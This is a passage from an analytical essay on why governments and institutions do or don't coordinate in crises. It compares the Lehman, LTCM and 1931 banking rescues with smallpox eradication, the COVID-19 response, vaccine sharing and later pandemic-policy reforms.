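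Ten years later the New York Fed tried to repeat this. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with large losses on property, was running out of cash. On Friday 12 September 2008, officials summoned 12 chief executives to the same building. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas 2010), the official inquiry for the bankruptcy court, quotes the New York Fed's chief lawyer as saying that he wanted Wall Street to treat LTCM as the model. But the bankers were thinking of Bear Stearns, which JPMorgan had bought with the help of a $29 billion loan from the Fed in March. They had reason to hope that the Fed would lend again.

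CNNMoney's *Three days that shook the world* (2008) reports that officials told the heads of Wall Street's biggest banks to find a private solution for Lehman Brothers within 48 hours or face a catastrophic collapse. The Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, said that the government would not contribute any money. But the New York Fed's draft plan was to decide how much it would lend and keep the figure secret. One of Lehman's lawyers called this a game of chicken in his evidence to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up and which recounts the episode in *September 2008*.

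The bankers worried about financing a bargain for a competitor, but according to Valukas they agreed to provide at least $20 billion so that the British bank Barclays could buy Lehman without its worst assets. Then the New York Fed asked Barclays to guarantee Lehman's trades until the sale was complete. British rules required a shareholder vote for that, which would have taken weeks, and the British regulator would not waive the vote. Alistair Darling, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, later confirmed that he had vetoed the deal. He did not want British taxpayers to stand behind an American bank that might collapse a week later. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday.

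Much of the evidence that the banks would have paid comes from American officials, who had an obvious motive to blame London. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission writes in one place that the banks failed to agree and in another that a deal seemed to be in place by Saturday night. John Thain, the head of Merrill Lynch, thought the hole in Lehman's accounts was larger than the other banks would finance. He concluded that Merrill would be the next to fail and spent the weekend selling it to Bank of America. The sale saved his firm and was the kind of private exit that tempted players in the experiments.

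A rescue of Lehman might not have prevented the crisis. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, thought the crisis would probably have happened anyway, in a different way. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, said that Lehman was probably insolvent and that a loan would have been wasted. But the Fed gave the inquiry no written analysis showing that Lehman lacked enough collateral, and a few days after the bankruptcy Bernanke had given a different reason for not rescuing the bank, saying that investors had had time to prepare.

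The differences from 1998 help explain why Lehman was not rescued. LTCM's rescuers were mostly healthy, faced a fixed bill and could agree among themselves. Lehman's potential rescuers needed their cash because any of them might fail next, the guarantee had no clear limit, and a foreign government could say no. Darling was protecting his country's interests, as the 14 firms had protected theirs.

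### Vienna 1931 and London 1933

Governments also helped decide the response in 1931, and the result was much worse. On 11 May Austria's largest bank, the Creditanstalt, revealed heavy losses. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money even after the Austrian government had guaranteed the bank's debts. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks had set up a year earlier, arranged a loan. Twelve national banks took part, according to EBSCO's *Credit-Anstalt Bank of Austria Fails*.

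This took almost three weeks, and Austria had used up the money by 5 June. Credit Writedowns (2009), a finance blog, describes what happened next. The BIS had a second loan ready by 14 June, on condition that Austria also borrow 150 million schillings abroad for two or three years. France then insisted that Austria give up its planned customs union with Germany. The Austrian government refused and fell. The run moved on to Germany, and in September Britain had to leave the gold standard, under which countries exchanged their currencies for gold at a fixed price.

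France feared a stronger Germany more than it feared an Austrian bank failure, and the emergency gave it leverage. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) could not overrule France. *Central Bank Cooperation 1930-1932, A Reappraisal* (Flores Zendejas and Nodari, 2023) finds that the BIS tried to become an international lender of last resort but depended on the discretion of its member central banks.

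A faster loan might not have been enough. *The Austrian Banking Crisis Of 1931* (Macher, 2018) argues that years of lending to failing industrial companies had made Austria's big banks insolvent. In *The Creditanstalt Crisis of 1931*, Gil Aguado found documents showing that the Austrian central bank had secretly sent money to the Creditanstalt through British and American banks, to compensate it for taking over a bankrupt bank. Officials had managed to coordinate on hiding the problem, which left a larger one to deal with in 1931.

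When a banking panic began in France in November 1930, the Bank of France lent mainly to banks whose directors were among its own shareholders. This lending was too limited to stop the panic, which spread to the favoured banks. The government eventually had to rescue the Bank of France, and the shareholders lost control of the bank.

| Crisis | Who had to agree | Who could pay | Time to agree | Result |
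|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 | New York banks and trusts | The banks, with Treasury help | Two weeks of daily emergencies | Panic ended, but a deep recession followed |
| 1931 | Rival governments and central banks | Mainly France and the United States, which held most of the gold | About five weeks | Spread to Germany and Britain |
| 1998 | 16 firms with money at stake | The firms themselves | Two days | Orderly sale of the fund |
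| 2008 (Lehman) | The banks, a buyer and two governments | The banks in part, but no private firm would give the guarantee | One weekend | Bankruptcy and worldwide panic |

The negotiators of 1931 had the most time, apart from a few frantic days, so time can't explain these results. In both failures, a government had a separate interest and the power to block a deal. But these are only four famous cases, and both failures also involved institutions that may have been insolvent.

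In June 1933 delegates from 66 countries met in London to revive trade and steady their currencies. On 3 July President Roosevelt, who had taken the United States off gold that spring, publicly rejected even a temporary agreement on exchange rates, and the conference achieved little. Although it has become a standard example of leaders failing to cooperate, an agreement to hold currencies steady might have meant coordinating on the wrong policy. The economists Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs showed in 1985 that countries that left gold early tended to recover sooner.

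### From Lehman to the G20

On 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Fed lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG and took a stake of almost 80%. AIG had promised to cover banks' losses on mortgage securities and could not pay. Paulson said the government rescued AIG but not Lehman because AIG owned sound insurance companies that a lender could rely on, while Lehman had no comparable assets. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission still thought the inconsistency added to the panic. John Mack, who ran Morgan Stanley, told the commission that firms like his then experienced a classic bank run.

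Paulson asked Congress for $700 billion. On 29 September the House of Representatives rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205, and American share prices fell by 7% that day. On 3 October the House passed an amended bill by 263 to 171, after nearly sixty members switched from no to yes. Many had voted no because their voters hated the idea of rescuing bankers, but after the crash those voters could see what might happen to their own savings.

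Ten days later Paulson called in the heads of nine large banks and pressed all of them to accept government capital, $125 billion in total. Some said they didn't need it. He insisted that all nine take it because a bank that took the money alone would have looked weak. Fear of looking weak had also stopped the trust presidents from calling a meeting in 1907.

The largest international measure, the Fed's swap lines with other central banks, got much less public attention. European banks had borrowed heavily in dollars, which the European Central Bank (ECB) cannot create. In a swap, the Fed gave the ECB dollars in exchange for euros, and both agreed to reverse the trade later at the same exchange rate. The ECB lent the dollars to its banks and bore the loss if the banks failed to repay. By the end of October the Fed had swap lines with 14 central banks. Together they owed it more than $580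 billion at the peak in December, and they repaid it all. But the Fed chose its partners, giving Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore lines of up to $30 billion each and none to Iceland, whose banks were collapsing.

In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met in London and promised to triple the International Monetary Fund's resources to $750 billion. They also announced a package worth $1.1 trillion and repeated a pledge not to raise trade barriers. The summit looked very successful compared with the London Economic Conference of 1933.

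The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *The System Worked* (2014) that international institutions mostly did what the 2008 financial crisis required. World trade and output at first fell about as fast as they had after 1929, but they recovered much sooner, and there was no tariff war. Eric Helleiner disagrees in *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014). He argues that the G20 mattered less than it seemed to, because governments chose their spending programmes largely for domestic reasons, and that the Fed's swap lines did far more to stop the panic. He also thinks the basic structure of world finance, including the dominance of the dollar, changed little.

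Drezner and Helleiner agree about most of what happened, but Drezner asks whether the world economy got through the crisis, while Helleiner asks whether cooperation was the reason and whether anything changed afterwards. If Helleiner is right about the swap lines, the rescue looks more like deflecting an asteroid than keeping a climate treaty, because one capable institution, the Federal Reserve, could do most of it. The Fed also had a selfish reason to act, since desperate European banks would otherwise have dumped American assets.

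### Does somebody have to be in charge?

This fits the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's argument in *The World in Depression* (1973) that a stable world economy needs one leading country to lend in a crisis and keep its markets open when others are in trouble. Britain played this role before 1914. By 1931 it no longer could, the United States was not yet willing to, and each country protected itself at the others' expense.

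Eichengreen argues that even Britain's leadership depended on help. When Barings Bank nearly failed in 1890, the Bank of England borrowed gold from France and Russia. In 1985 the political scientist Duncan Snidal showed that, in theory, a small group of states can provide the same stability as a single leader. If Macher is right about Austria's banks, a willing leader in 1931 would have had to absorb losses as well as lend cash for a few weeks.

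The 2008 crisis supports Kindleberger's argument, because the Fed did for other countries roughly what nobody had done in 1931. But gold no longer limited how much central banks could lend, as it had in 1931, and the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, had spent much of his academic career studying the Great Depression. A system with one leader also depends on that leader's willingness to help, and the Fed did not help Iceland, whose largest banks collapsed that October.

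### The warnings before 2007

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the 2008 crisis was avoidable, though four of its ten members dissented. KUNC's *Human Action and Inaction Caused 2008 Financial Crisis, Report Concludes* (2011) quotes the commission's finding that the heads of finance and their regulators ignored warnings, "a big miss, not a stumble". Raghuram Rajan, then the International Monetary Fund's chief economist, gave one of the best-known warnings in 2005, when he told a meeting of central bankers that bonuses encouraged traders to take hidden risks. Larry Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, called the premise of Rajan's talk slightly Luddite.

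Pay is part of the explanation. Suppose the head of a bank gets a $20 million bonus for every year the boom lasts, and each year there is a 10% chance of a crash that would cost him $100 million in shares. If he stays in, his expected bonus is $18 million a year and his expected loss is $10 million, so he stays, because he doesn't count anyone else's losses. The legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk and two colleagues calculated in 2010 that the top five executives at Lehman had taken out about $1 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Bear Stearns about $1.4 billion. Their remaining shares lost most of their value, but they kept the money they had already taken out.

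Many of the people involved also seem to have believed that the boom was safe. In 2014 Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong studied the home sales and purchases of middle managers in the mortgage securities business. The managers had not sold their homes before the crash, and many had bought second or larger ones, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had known a crash was coming.

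A bank that stopped lending in 2005 would have lost customers and staff to rivals for two years before anyone could see that it was right, and its restraint would barely have reduced the danger to the system. Banks therefore faced a prisoner's dilemma. Chuck Prince, the head of Citigroup, said in July 2007 that while the music was playing, his bank had to get up and dance. Nobody knew how much bad lending the system could bear, so it was also true that no single loan looked like the one that would bring it down. Once a run starts, however, the danger is obvious, people often know roughly how much money would stop it, and those who contribute can save themselves.

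Even officials who took the danger seriously feared that preparing for it would set it off. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, New York Fed staff hesitated to ask for Lehman's derivatives contracts in August 2008 because they feared the request would send a hugely negative signal. Setting up an industry group to plan for a failure might also "spook the market". As a result, officials were badly informed when Lehman failed. Valukas reports that they had not known that its London business depended entirely on its New York parent for cash.

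### Reforms and their reversal

Reform after the panic of 1907 took six years. In 1910 Senator Nelson Aldrich took three Wall Street bankers and a Treasury official to a private island club, supposedly to hunt ducks, and they secretly drafted a plan for a central bank. The plan stalled in the Senate because private banks would have dominated the new institution. The 1913 law that created the Federal Reserve was similar, but it gave control to a board appointed by the president, as Liberty Street Economics explains. The bankers had supplied much of the design, which became acceptable once their opponents changed who would control the central bank.

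Regulators moved faster after 2008. Basel III, an international agreement of 2010, raised the minimum amount of shareholders' money in a bank from 2% to 4.5% of its risk-adjusted assets and added a buffer of 2.5%. A bank with $100 of average-risk loans therefore needs about $7 of shareholders' money, so shareholders bear the first $7 of losses. Large banks also need enough cash and easily sold assets to survive thirty days of heavy withdrawals. Congress stopped the Fed from rescuing single firms as it had rescued AIG, which may make the next panic harder to contain.

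The rules began to weaken once the fear had faded. In 2018 Congress exempted many American banks with assets below $250 billion from the strictest requirements. Greg Becker, who ran Silicon Valley Bank, had lobbied for lighter treatment of banks like his. On 9 March 2023 the bank's depositors withdrew $42 billion and asked to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning. In its review, the Fed blamed the bank's managers and slow supervisors, and found that the weaker rules had contributed to the bank's failure.

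Officials again contained the damage within days by guaranteeing all the bank's deposits, the large majority of which exceeded the insurance limit. A private rescue in Morgan's style was less successful. Eleven banks deposited $30 billion in First Republic, another troubled bank, but it failed about six weeks later.

Credit Suisse collapsed the same month, although it met Basel III's capital requirements. Over a weekend, the Swiss government arranged for UBS, a rival bank, to buy it and used emergency powers to skip the shareholder votes, the kind of obstacle that had stopped Barclays in 2008. The regulator also wiped out 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's bonds. A Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that this was unlawful, and the regulator appealed.

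Several governments have loosened the rules since then. In November 2025 American regulators cut a capital requirement for the largest banks, effective April 2026. They had estimated that the change would let the banks' main subsidiaries hold over $200 billion less capital, though only about $13 billion of that could leave the banking groups. In December the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for banks' capital from 14% to 13% of risk-adjusted assets. Defenders of the American change reasonably argue that the old requirement discouraged banks from trading safe government bonds. Switzerland, whose last banking crisis was more recent, proposed a stricter rule in June 2025 that would make UBS hold up to $26 billion more capital.

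Acemoglu and Robinson argue that concessions to the poor lasted because the vote gave the poor the power to defend them. Depositors and taxpayers gained no such power after 2008. Banks lobby on capital rules every year, while most voters think about those rules only in a crisis.

### Whom the rescues saved

The rescues of 2008 cost taxpayers less than most people expected. The American government eventually made a profit of about $23 billion on AIG, and most of the banks repaid their capital with interest. But AIG's trading partners were paid in full with the rescue money, including about $13 billion to Goldman Sachs. In a bankruptcy, they would probably have taken losses. Meanwhile, American unemployment reached 10%, and several million families lost their homes.

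The rescue spared ordinary people the much greater harm of a complete banking collapse, and it did not protect all elites, since Lehman's shareholders lost everything. But self-interest led the people in charge to save the system they depended on, and they had much less reason to help someone behind on a mortgage. The same could happen in any disaster where the powerful can limit the harm to themselves while others still suffer.

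Financial panics are also unusually easy to stop, because people in a panic want money, and a modern central bank can create unlimited amounts of its own currency within hours. It can't make bad loans good, and creating too much money causes inflation. But no one can produce vaccine doses or recall a missile by changing a number in an account. Many financial failures are also reversible. The Knickerbocker Trust, whose closure set off the panic of October 1907, raised $2.4 million of new capital and reopened the following March.

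## Pandemics

Ending an epidemic, unlike stopping a bank panic, takes months or years of work in many countries, some of them too poor or disorganised to do their part. Even so, governments have eradicated one human disease, smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. They did it during the Cold War, and the United States and the Soviet Union were the largest outside contributors.

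### Why rivals eradicated smallpox

A disease's reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. If R is 5 in a population without immunity, vaccinating more than four in five people brings it below 1, and the disease dies out locally. But travellers can bring it back, as when smallpox returned to Botswana from South Africa. A country can safely stop vaccinating only once every other country has eliminated the disease too, which makes eradication a weakest-link problem.

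Barrett asks in *Global Disease Eradication* when self-interest is enough to get countries to eradicate a disease. Suppose each country spends $10 million a year on vaccination and border checks, and could get rid of the disease at home with a single $60 million campaign. At 5% interest, never having to spend the $10 million again is worth $200 million.

- If all the others eliminate the disease, a country gains $140 million by joining them.
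- If even one other country fails, it spends the $60 million and still has to vaccinate.

This is a coordination game, but the last country may have different incentives. If it spends only $2 million a year on the disease, ending that expense is worth $40 million, so it won't pay for a $60 million campaign. Barrett shows that this can happen even when all countries start out identical, because each country that eliminates the disease sends fewer infections to the last one, which then has less reason to act. Someone else has to cover the remaining $20 million, and any of the other countries would gain even if it paid the whole amount alone.

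Eradicating smallpox was an unusually good investment. In *Control and Eradication*, Miller, Barrett and Henderson estimate the benefits at about $1.42 billion a year, nearly five times the $298 million cost of the whole campaign. They also give a benefit-cost ratio of 159 to 1, which matches the result of counting the benefits forever and discounting them at 3% a year. At 7%, the ratio would be 68 to 1. According to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, the countries that still had smallpox paid about two-thirds of the cost, mostly from money they were already spending to control the disease.

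The superpowers had their own reasons to help. The United States had no smallpox left, but vaccination, its side effects and checks at ports cost the country about $150 million a year, including lost work. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* puts American spending on the campaign at $32 million, which the country would recoup in about eleven weeks once those costs ended. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease by 1936 but still recorded hundreds of imported cases a year. It proposed eradication in 1958, when it returned to the World Health Organization (WHO) after years of absence, and supplied 1.4 billion doses of vaccine.

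Both superpowers also wanted prestige. The United States was reluctant to support the smallpox campaign at first because it was backing a rival campaign against malaria. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* describes how President Johnson backed smallpox eradication in 1965, when the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. Competition for influence there gave each superpower a reason to contribute more. Neither could gain an advantage over the other by withholding cooperation, as it might have in an arms race.

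Yet the campaign almost didn't happen. In 1966 the WHO's members spent three days debating a budget of $2.4 million a year and approved it with 60 votes, two more than it needed. In the first seven years, donors gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) finds this puzzling because, in theory, free riding should not have threatened the financing. Eradication saved the United States more in one year than the $98 million that all international donors spent on the whole campaign, so the country could have paid that amount itself and still come out ahead.

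Disbelief is probably part of the answer. Henderson and Klepac (2013), in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, recall that many countries and the WHO's own director-general doubted that eradication was possible. The doubters had good evidence, since four earlier attempts to eradicate other diseases had failed, including a malaria campaign that cost more than $2.5 billion. Even Donald Henderson, who ran the smallpox programme, was not confident of success until 1975. Early success in West Africa, where health services were among the weakest in the world, changed the doubters' minds.

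By 1973 only five of the 31 countries that had smallpox in 1967 still had it, but eradicating it in those five was difficult. A fairly low estimate put India's benefits from eradication at $150 million a year, against costs of about $17 million, but its first campaign failed for administrative reasons. *Towards the endgame and beyond* notes that famine was a much bigger problem for Ethiopia than the mild form of smallpox circulating there. Ethiopia was also in a civil war. Somalia had an outbreak near the end, and officials there hid cases until they became epidemics. Henderson's teams found the last natural case in Somalia in October 1977.

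Leaders in Washington and Moscow were vaccinated and had little to fear from smallpox. The eradication campaign therefore shows that rivals can coordinate when the work is cheap and makes both of them look good, but it provides little evidence about whether leaders will coordinate to protect themselves. Smallpox was also easier to eradicate than most diseases, because every patient had a recognisable rash and the vaccine survived tropical heat.

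Polio often spreads without visible symptoms, and the campaign against it has cost more than $18 billion and missed its original target date of 2000 by decades. A few local leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano endangered the campaign by claiming that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and drugs that caused sterility. Vaccination in northern Nigeria stopped for months after these claims. The disease spread to at least nine countries that had been free of it, and health workers had to run extra campaigns across an area with more than 300 million people.

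### Prepared on paper

Before COVID-19, leaders had plenty of warning that a pandemic was possible. In September 2019, a board convened by the World Bank and the WHO described a fast-moving airborne pandemic that could kill up to 80 million people, according to *A World at Risk*, published at the time by CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. That warning came too late to change much, but the board's chairs also wrote that governments had carried out many recommendations from the 2009 flu pandemic and the 2014–16 Ebola outbreak badly or not at all. Their foreword, quoted in Altinget's *World at risk of pandemics, warns global monitoring board*, called this a "cycle of panic and neglect". The United States, for example, gave out about 85 million high-grade masks from its emergency stockpile in 2009, never replaced most of them, and had about 12 million usable ones in the stockpile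 when COVID-19 arrived.

A month after the board's warning, the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by how well prepared they were. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, according to *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*. Both then had more COVID-19 deaths per person than most other rich countries.

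The wider evidence is less damning. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a study of 177 countries up to September 2021, found no link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died, after adjusting for differences such as age. Countries where people trusted each other and their government had fewer infections. If trust was the cause, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by about 40%. It is far from certain that trust was the cause, however, because trusting countries differ from others in many ways.

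The relationship also changed over time. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt 2022) found that, in the larger countries of the European Union plus Britain, better-prepared countries had higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 the correlation had disappeared, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. A 2023 study by Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, which allowed for undercounted deaths and for age, also found that higher-scoring countries did better. Laboratories and hospitals probably did help, but only when somebody decided to use them, and a president's behavior was harder to capture in the index than the number of laboratories.

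### Late but strong

The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but Western governments did little for most of February. Britain locked down on 23 March. Cases had been doubling about every three days, so a week's delay meant roughly five times as many infections. In November 2025 Britain's official inquiry called the response "too little, too late" and cited modelling which suggested that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020, nearly half the total.

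The response to COVID-19 was more drastic than many pessimists had expected. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a mid-2020 LessWrong post by Sammy Martin, collects forecasts that turned out too gloomy ("X-risks" are threats to humanity's existence). Robin Hanson warned in March that governments shouldn't expect much from copying a few surface features of China's policy, but New Zealand and Germany soon suppressed the virus with only some of China's measures. British behavioural scientists doubted that the public would obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected. Government modellers predicted that London would run out of intensive-care beds, and it did not.

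Martin named the pattern after a joke in a Terry Pratchett novel, "Morituri Nolumus Mori", or "we who are about to die don't want to". He argues that people and governments plan as badly as pessimists think, but react more forcefully than pessimists expect once a danger is visible.

One of his examples should count for less than the others. On 1 March 2020 Wei Dai predicted that half the world would catch the virus and 190 to 760 million people would die. The WHO later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Dai was about right on infections. More than 40% of the world's population had caught the virus by late 2021, and the Omicron variant soon raised the share well above half. But for as many people to die as Dai predicted, the virus would have had to kill 5% to 20% of those infected, and it killed fewer than 1% in most populations. Imperial College London estimated in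 March 2020 that about 40 million people would die within a year if nobody did anything. So most of Dai's error came from overestimating how deadly the virus was, as Martin partly acknowledged, and the reaction to it accounts for something like the gap between 40 million and 15 million.

### Did fear hold R near 1?

Martin claimed that fear acted like a thermostat. When cases rose, people stayed home and officials tightened the rules, so R fell below 1. When cases fell, people went out again and R rose. He thought this explained why R was close to 1 in the United States, which had no coordinated national strategy. Lockdowns pushed R down to between 0.6 and 0.8 in Europe and to about 0.4 in Wuhan. He argued that if fear alone could hold R at 1, adding a little planning would be enough to shrink the epidemic.

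There is good evidence that most Americans who stayed away from shops in spring 2020 did so by choice. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared businesses on either side of borders between places with different rules. Visits to shops fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those.

An R close to 1 is much weaker evidence, because it partly follows from arithmetic. If a country has as many new cases in December as it had in June, R averaged 1 in between, whatever people were thinking. Small departures from 1 also matter. With five days between one infection and the next, an R of 1.1 makes an epidemic more than five times larger in three months, while an R of 0.9 shrinks it by 85%. A country can also hold R at exactly 1 with ten deaths a day or with a thousand.

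As Americans got used to the danger of COVID-19, it took far more deaths to make them as cautious as before. They began staying at home in mid-March 2020, when the country was recording fewer than a hundred COVID-19 deaths a day. In January 2021 it was recording more than 3,000 a day, and many restaurants were open. More Americans died of COVID-19 in 2021, when there were vaccines, than in 2020.

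Governments also got used to the pandemic. On 21 September 2020, Britain's scientific advisers recommended a short lockdown, but the government did not impose a lockdown until 5 November, even though it had already been through one wave. The second wave killed more people than the first. This is the strongest evidence in the record against relying on late reactions, because the same leaders acted too late twice within eight months.

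Some governments did much better than the thermostat. Taiwan, which set up a national command centre after the SARS outbreak of 2003, recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. New Zealand eliminated the virus that June, but because other countries had not, it had to keep its border mostly closed until 2022, as Barrett's model predicts. China kept strict controls until December 2022, then dropped nearly all of them at once. Most of its people caught the virus within weeks, and estimates of the deaths range from about one million to two million.

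One reader of Martin's essay made the more basic objection that staying at home protected the person who did it, so the strong reaction may have been millions of people looking after themselves and benefiting everyone else as a side effect. That would also explain why most governments did so little in January and February, when the useful measures were tests, masks and border plans that no individual could buy. If the reader is right, late reactions will be weaker against a danger that nobody can escape by staying at home.

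### Leaders who caught the virus

COVID-19 also put leaders in personal danger, so it offers a test of whether frightened leaders change policy. By one 2020 estimate, the virus killed nearly one in twenty infected 75-year-olds, and several heads of government were close to that age or had other risk factors.

Boris Johnson had already announced Britain's lockdown when he tested positive for Covid-19 on 27 March 2020. He spent three nights in intensive care. Afterwards he blamed his weight for the severity of his illness and launched a campaign against obesity, which he had previously regarded as a private matter. He still resisted a second lockdown that autumn. Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil fell mildly ill in July and continued to oppose restrictions. Donald Trump spent three days in hospital in October, received an antibody treatment that ordinary patients could not yet get, and told Americans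 as he left not to be afraid of the virus.

Policy changed more when a new leader took over. President Pierre Nkurunziza of Burundi, who had played down the virus, died in June 2020, officially of a heart attack. His successor soon called the virus the country's worst enemy and began mass testing. President John Magufuli of Tanzania, who had declared his country free of COVID-19, died in March 2021, officially of heart trouble, though his opponents suspected the virus. His successor appointed an expert committee and was vaccinated on television.

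These are only a handful of cases, and the leaders who got infected were often those who had taken the virus least seriously to begin with. But illness may plausibly have changed so little because catching the virus reduces a leader's selfish reason to fight it. Someone who recovers is less likely to die of the same disease next month, and has learned that good doctors can keep him alive.

### Masks and vaccines

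Governments competed for supplies from the start. By April 2020, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of masks, medicines or other medical goods, according to the World Trade Organization. Germany banned mask exports in early March, while Italy was asking its neighbours for help. *The Corona-Pandemic*, a game-theoretic study, argues that the crisis needed cooperation and not only coordination. The restrictions on mask exports fit that argument, because a government gained by keeping its masks even if every other government shared.

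Developing a vaccine was a different kind of problem, because one success was enough for everybody. The American government committed more than $10 billion to vaccines in 2020, mostly by paying for doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Britain began vaccinating on 8 December, less than a year after scientists had identified the virus. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vaccines prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in their first year. Rich governments paid for the vaccines to protect their own citizens, and this may be the best thing elite self-interest achieved during the pandemic.

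Sharing the vaccines went much worse. COVAX, a scheme run by the WHO, CEPI and the vaccine fund Gavi, was supposed to buy vaccines for all countries together. In mid-2020 nobody knew which vaccine would succeed, so this looked like useful insurance even for rich countries, though they could also insure themselves by ordering several candidates. If each candidate independently had a 30% chance of working, signing seven contracts instead of one would raise a government's chance of getting a vaccine from 30% to 92%. By the end of 2020 Britain had ordered more than 350 million doses of seven candidates for 67 million people. Like the private option in the experiments, these contracts drew the richest countries away from the common effort.

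In January 2021 the WHO's director-general said that richer countries had given 39 million vaccine doses, while one of the poorest had given only 25 doses. COVAX relied heavily on a manufacturer in India, and when the Delta variant struck there in the spring, the Indian government stopped most vaccine exports until the autumn. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion. At the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Watson and colleagues estimated that meeting COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of the population in those countries would have averted 45% more deaths there.

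The waste was large because the virus was much more dangerous to old people. Infection killed perhaps one in 10,000 people aged 25, so a dose given to a 75-year-old abroad could save several hundred times as many lives as one given to a healthy 25-year-old at home. Rich countries had some selfish reason to share, since variants that arose elsewhere soon reached them and foreign lockdowns disrupted their trade. But their governments had to answer to young voters at home, and a single country's donations would have done little to stop new variants.

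### Soares's test

Governments tightened banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, though they later loosened them. In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, argued that COVID-19 had not led to even that much reform. Many people expected that a smaller disaster, or "warning shot", would make governments take AI seriously. In early 2021 Soares had suggested trying, as practice, to restrict laboratory work that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Some people suspect that such work caused the pandemic. Soares thought that restricting it should be easy, because governments often pay for it and hardly anybody profits from it. If a pandemic that had killed millions couldn't bring about a ban, he reasoned, a warning shot wouldn't bring about restrictions on a huge and profitable industry. More than a year later, he judged that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing".

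Several people disagreed with Soares. One pointed to threats that governments had acted on, including the September 11 attacks, the millennium bug, the poorly guarded nuclear weapons of the former Soviet Union, and asteroids. Others said a single case was weak evidence, since the same government can be good at one task and bad at another. Someone who had worked in Britain during the pandemic had found it surprisingly easy to influence policy, and another reader thought six to ten years was a normal time for a major reform. A defender replied that Soares had never claimed governments always fail, only that there might be no better chance to find out whether outsiders can make a government perform much better than usual, and that the early result was poor.

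Soares chose a somewhat unfair test. COVID-19 was an ambiguous warning about laboratories, since nobody has established whether the virus came from one or from animals. It was a very clear warning about mask shortages and slow testing, but American politicians responded badly to those problems too. The Biden administration asked for $30 billion for pandemic preparedness as part of a larger spending bill, and negotiators dropped the request.

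Countries that had an earlier warning of their own provide better evidence against Soares. In 2015 the disease MERS killed 38 people in South Korea and embarrassed its government, which then changed the law so it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. It approved its first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020. By the end of the year, the country had recorded about 900 deaths, against about 350,000 in the United States, which has roughly six times the population. Canada's experience was more mixed. It lost 44 people to SARS in 2003 and created a national public health agency, but by 2019 its system for spotting foreign outbreaks had largely stopped issuing alerts.

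### American policy since 2022

Soares's verdict was a little premature. In December 2022 Congress set up a permanent White House office for pandemics and barred the health department from funding research in countries such as China on viruses that could cause a pandemic. In May 2024 the Biden administration published stricter rules for risky research on pathogens, which were due to take effect a year later.

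On 5 May 2025, the day before those rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace them. His order stopped federal money for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended federal funding for such research at home until a new policy was ready, and the National Institutes of Health then suspended dozens of projects. Officials had 120 days to write the policy but missed the September deadline. The order could not by itself ban work that companies or foreign governments paid for.

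This is more than "approximately nothing", and it took five years, so the reader who counselled patience has a point. But it hardly shows that the government learned calmly from the disaster, because the same administration left the new pandemic office with almost no staff. In August 2025 it also cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that had arrived fastest in 2020. Many of Trump's supporters blamed the pandemic on a Chinese laboratory and distrusted the vaccines, and he adopted policies that addressed both views. A warning shot can lead leaders to change policy a great deal without bringing it closer to what experts would choose.

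### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

On 20 May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation, the WHO's members adopted the main international reform, the Pandemic Agreement. The committee vote before adoption was 124 to none, with 11 abstentions. The agreement commits countries to plan for outbreaks and to cooperate on research and supplies, but it gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccination.

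The most important bargain in the WHO's pandemic agreement is unfinished. Poorer countries are supposed to share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens quickly. In return, manufacturers that take part would make 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO during a pandemic, donating at least half of that. Countries can't sign the agreement until they have adopted an annex setting out the details, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The annex was due in May 2026, and early that year negotiators were still divided over how firmly to bind the companies.

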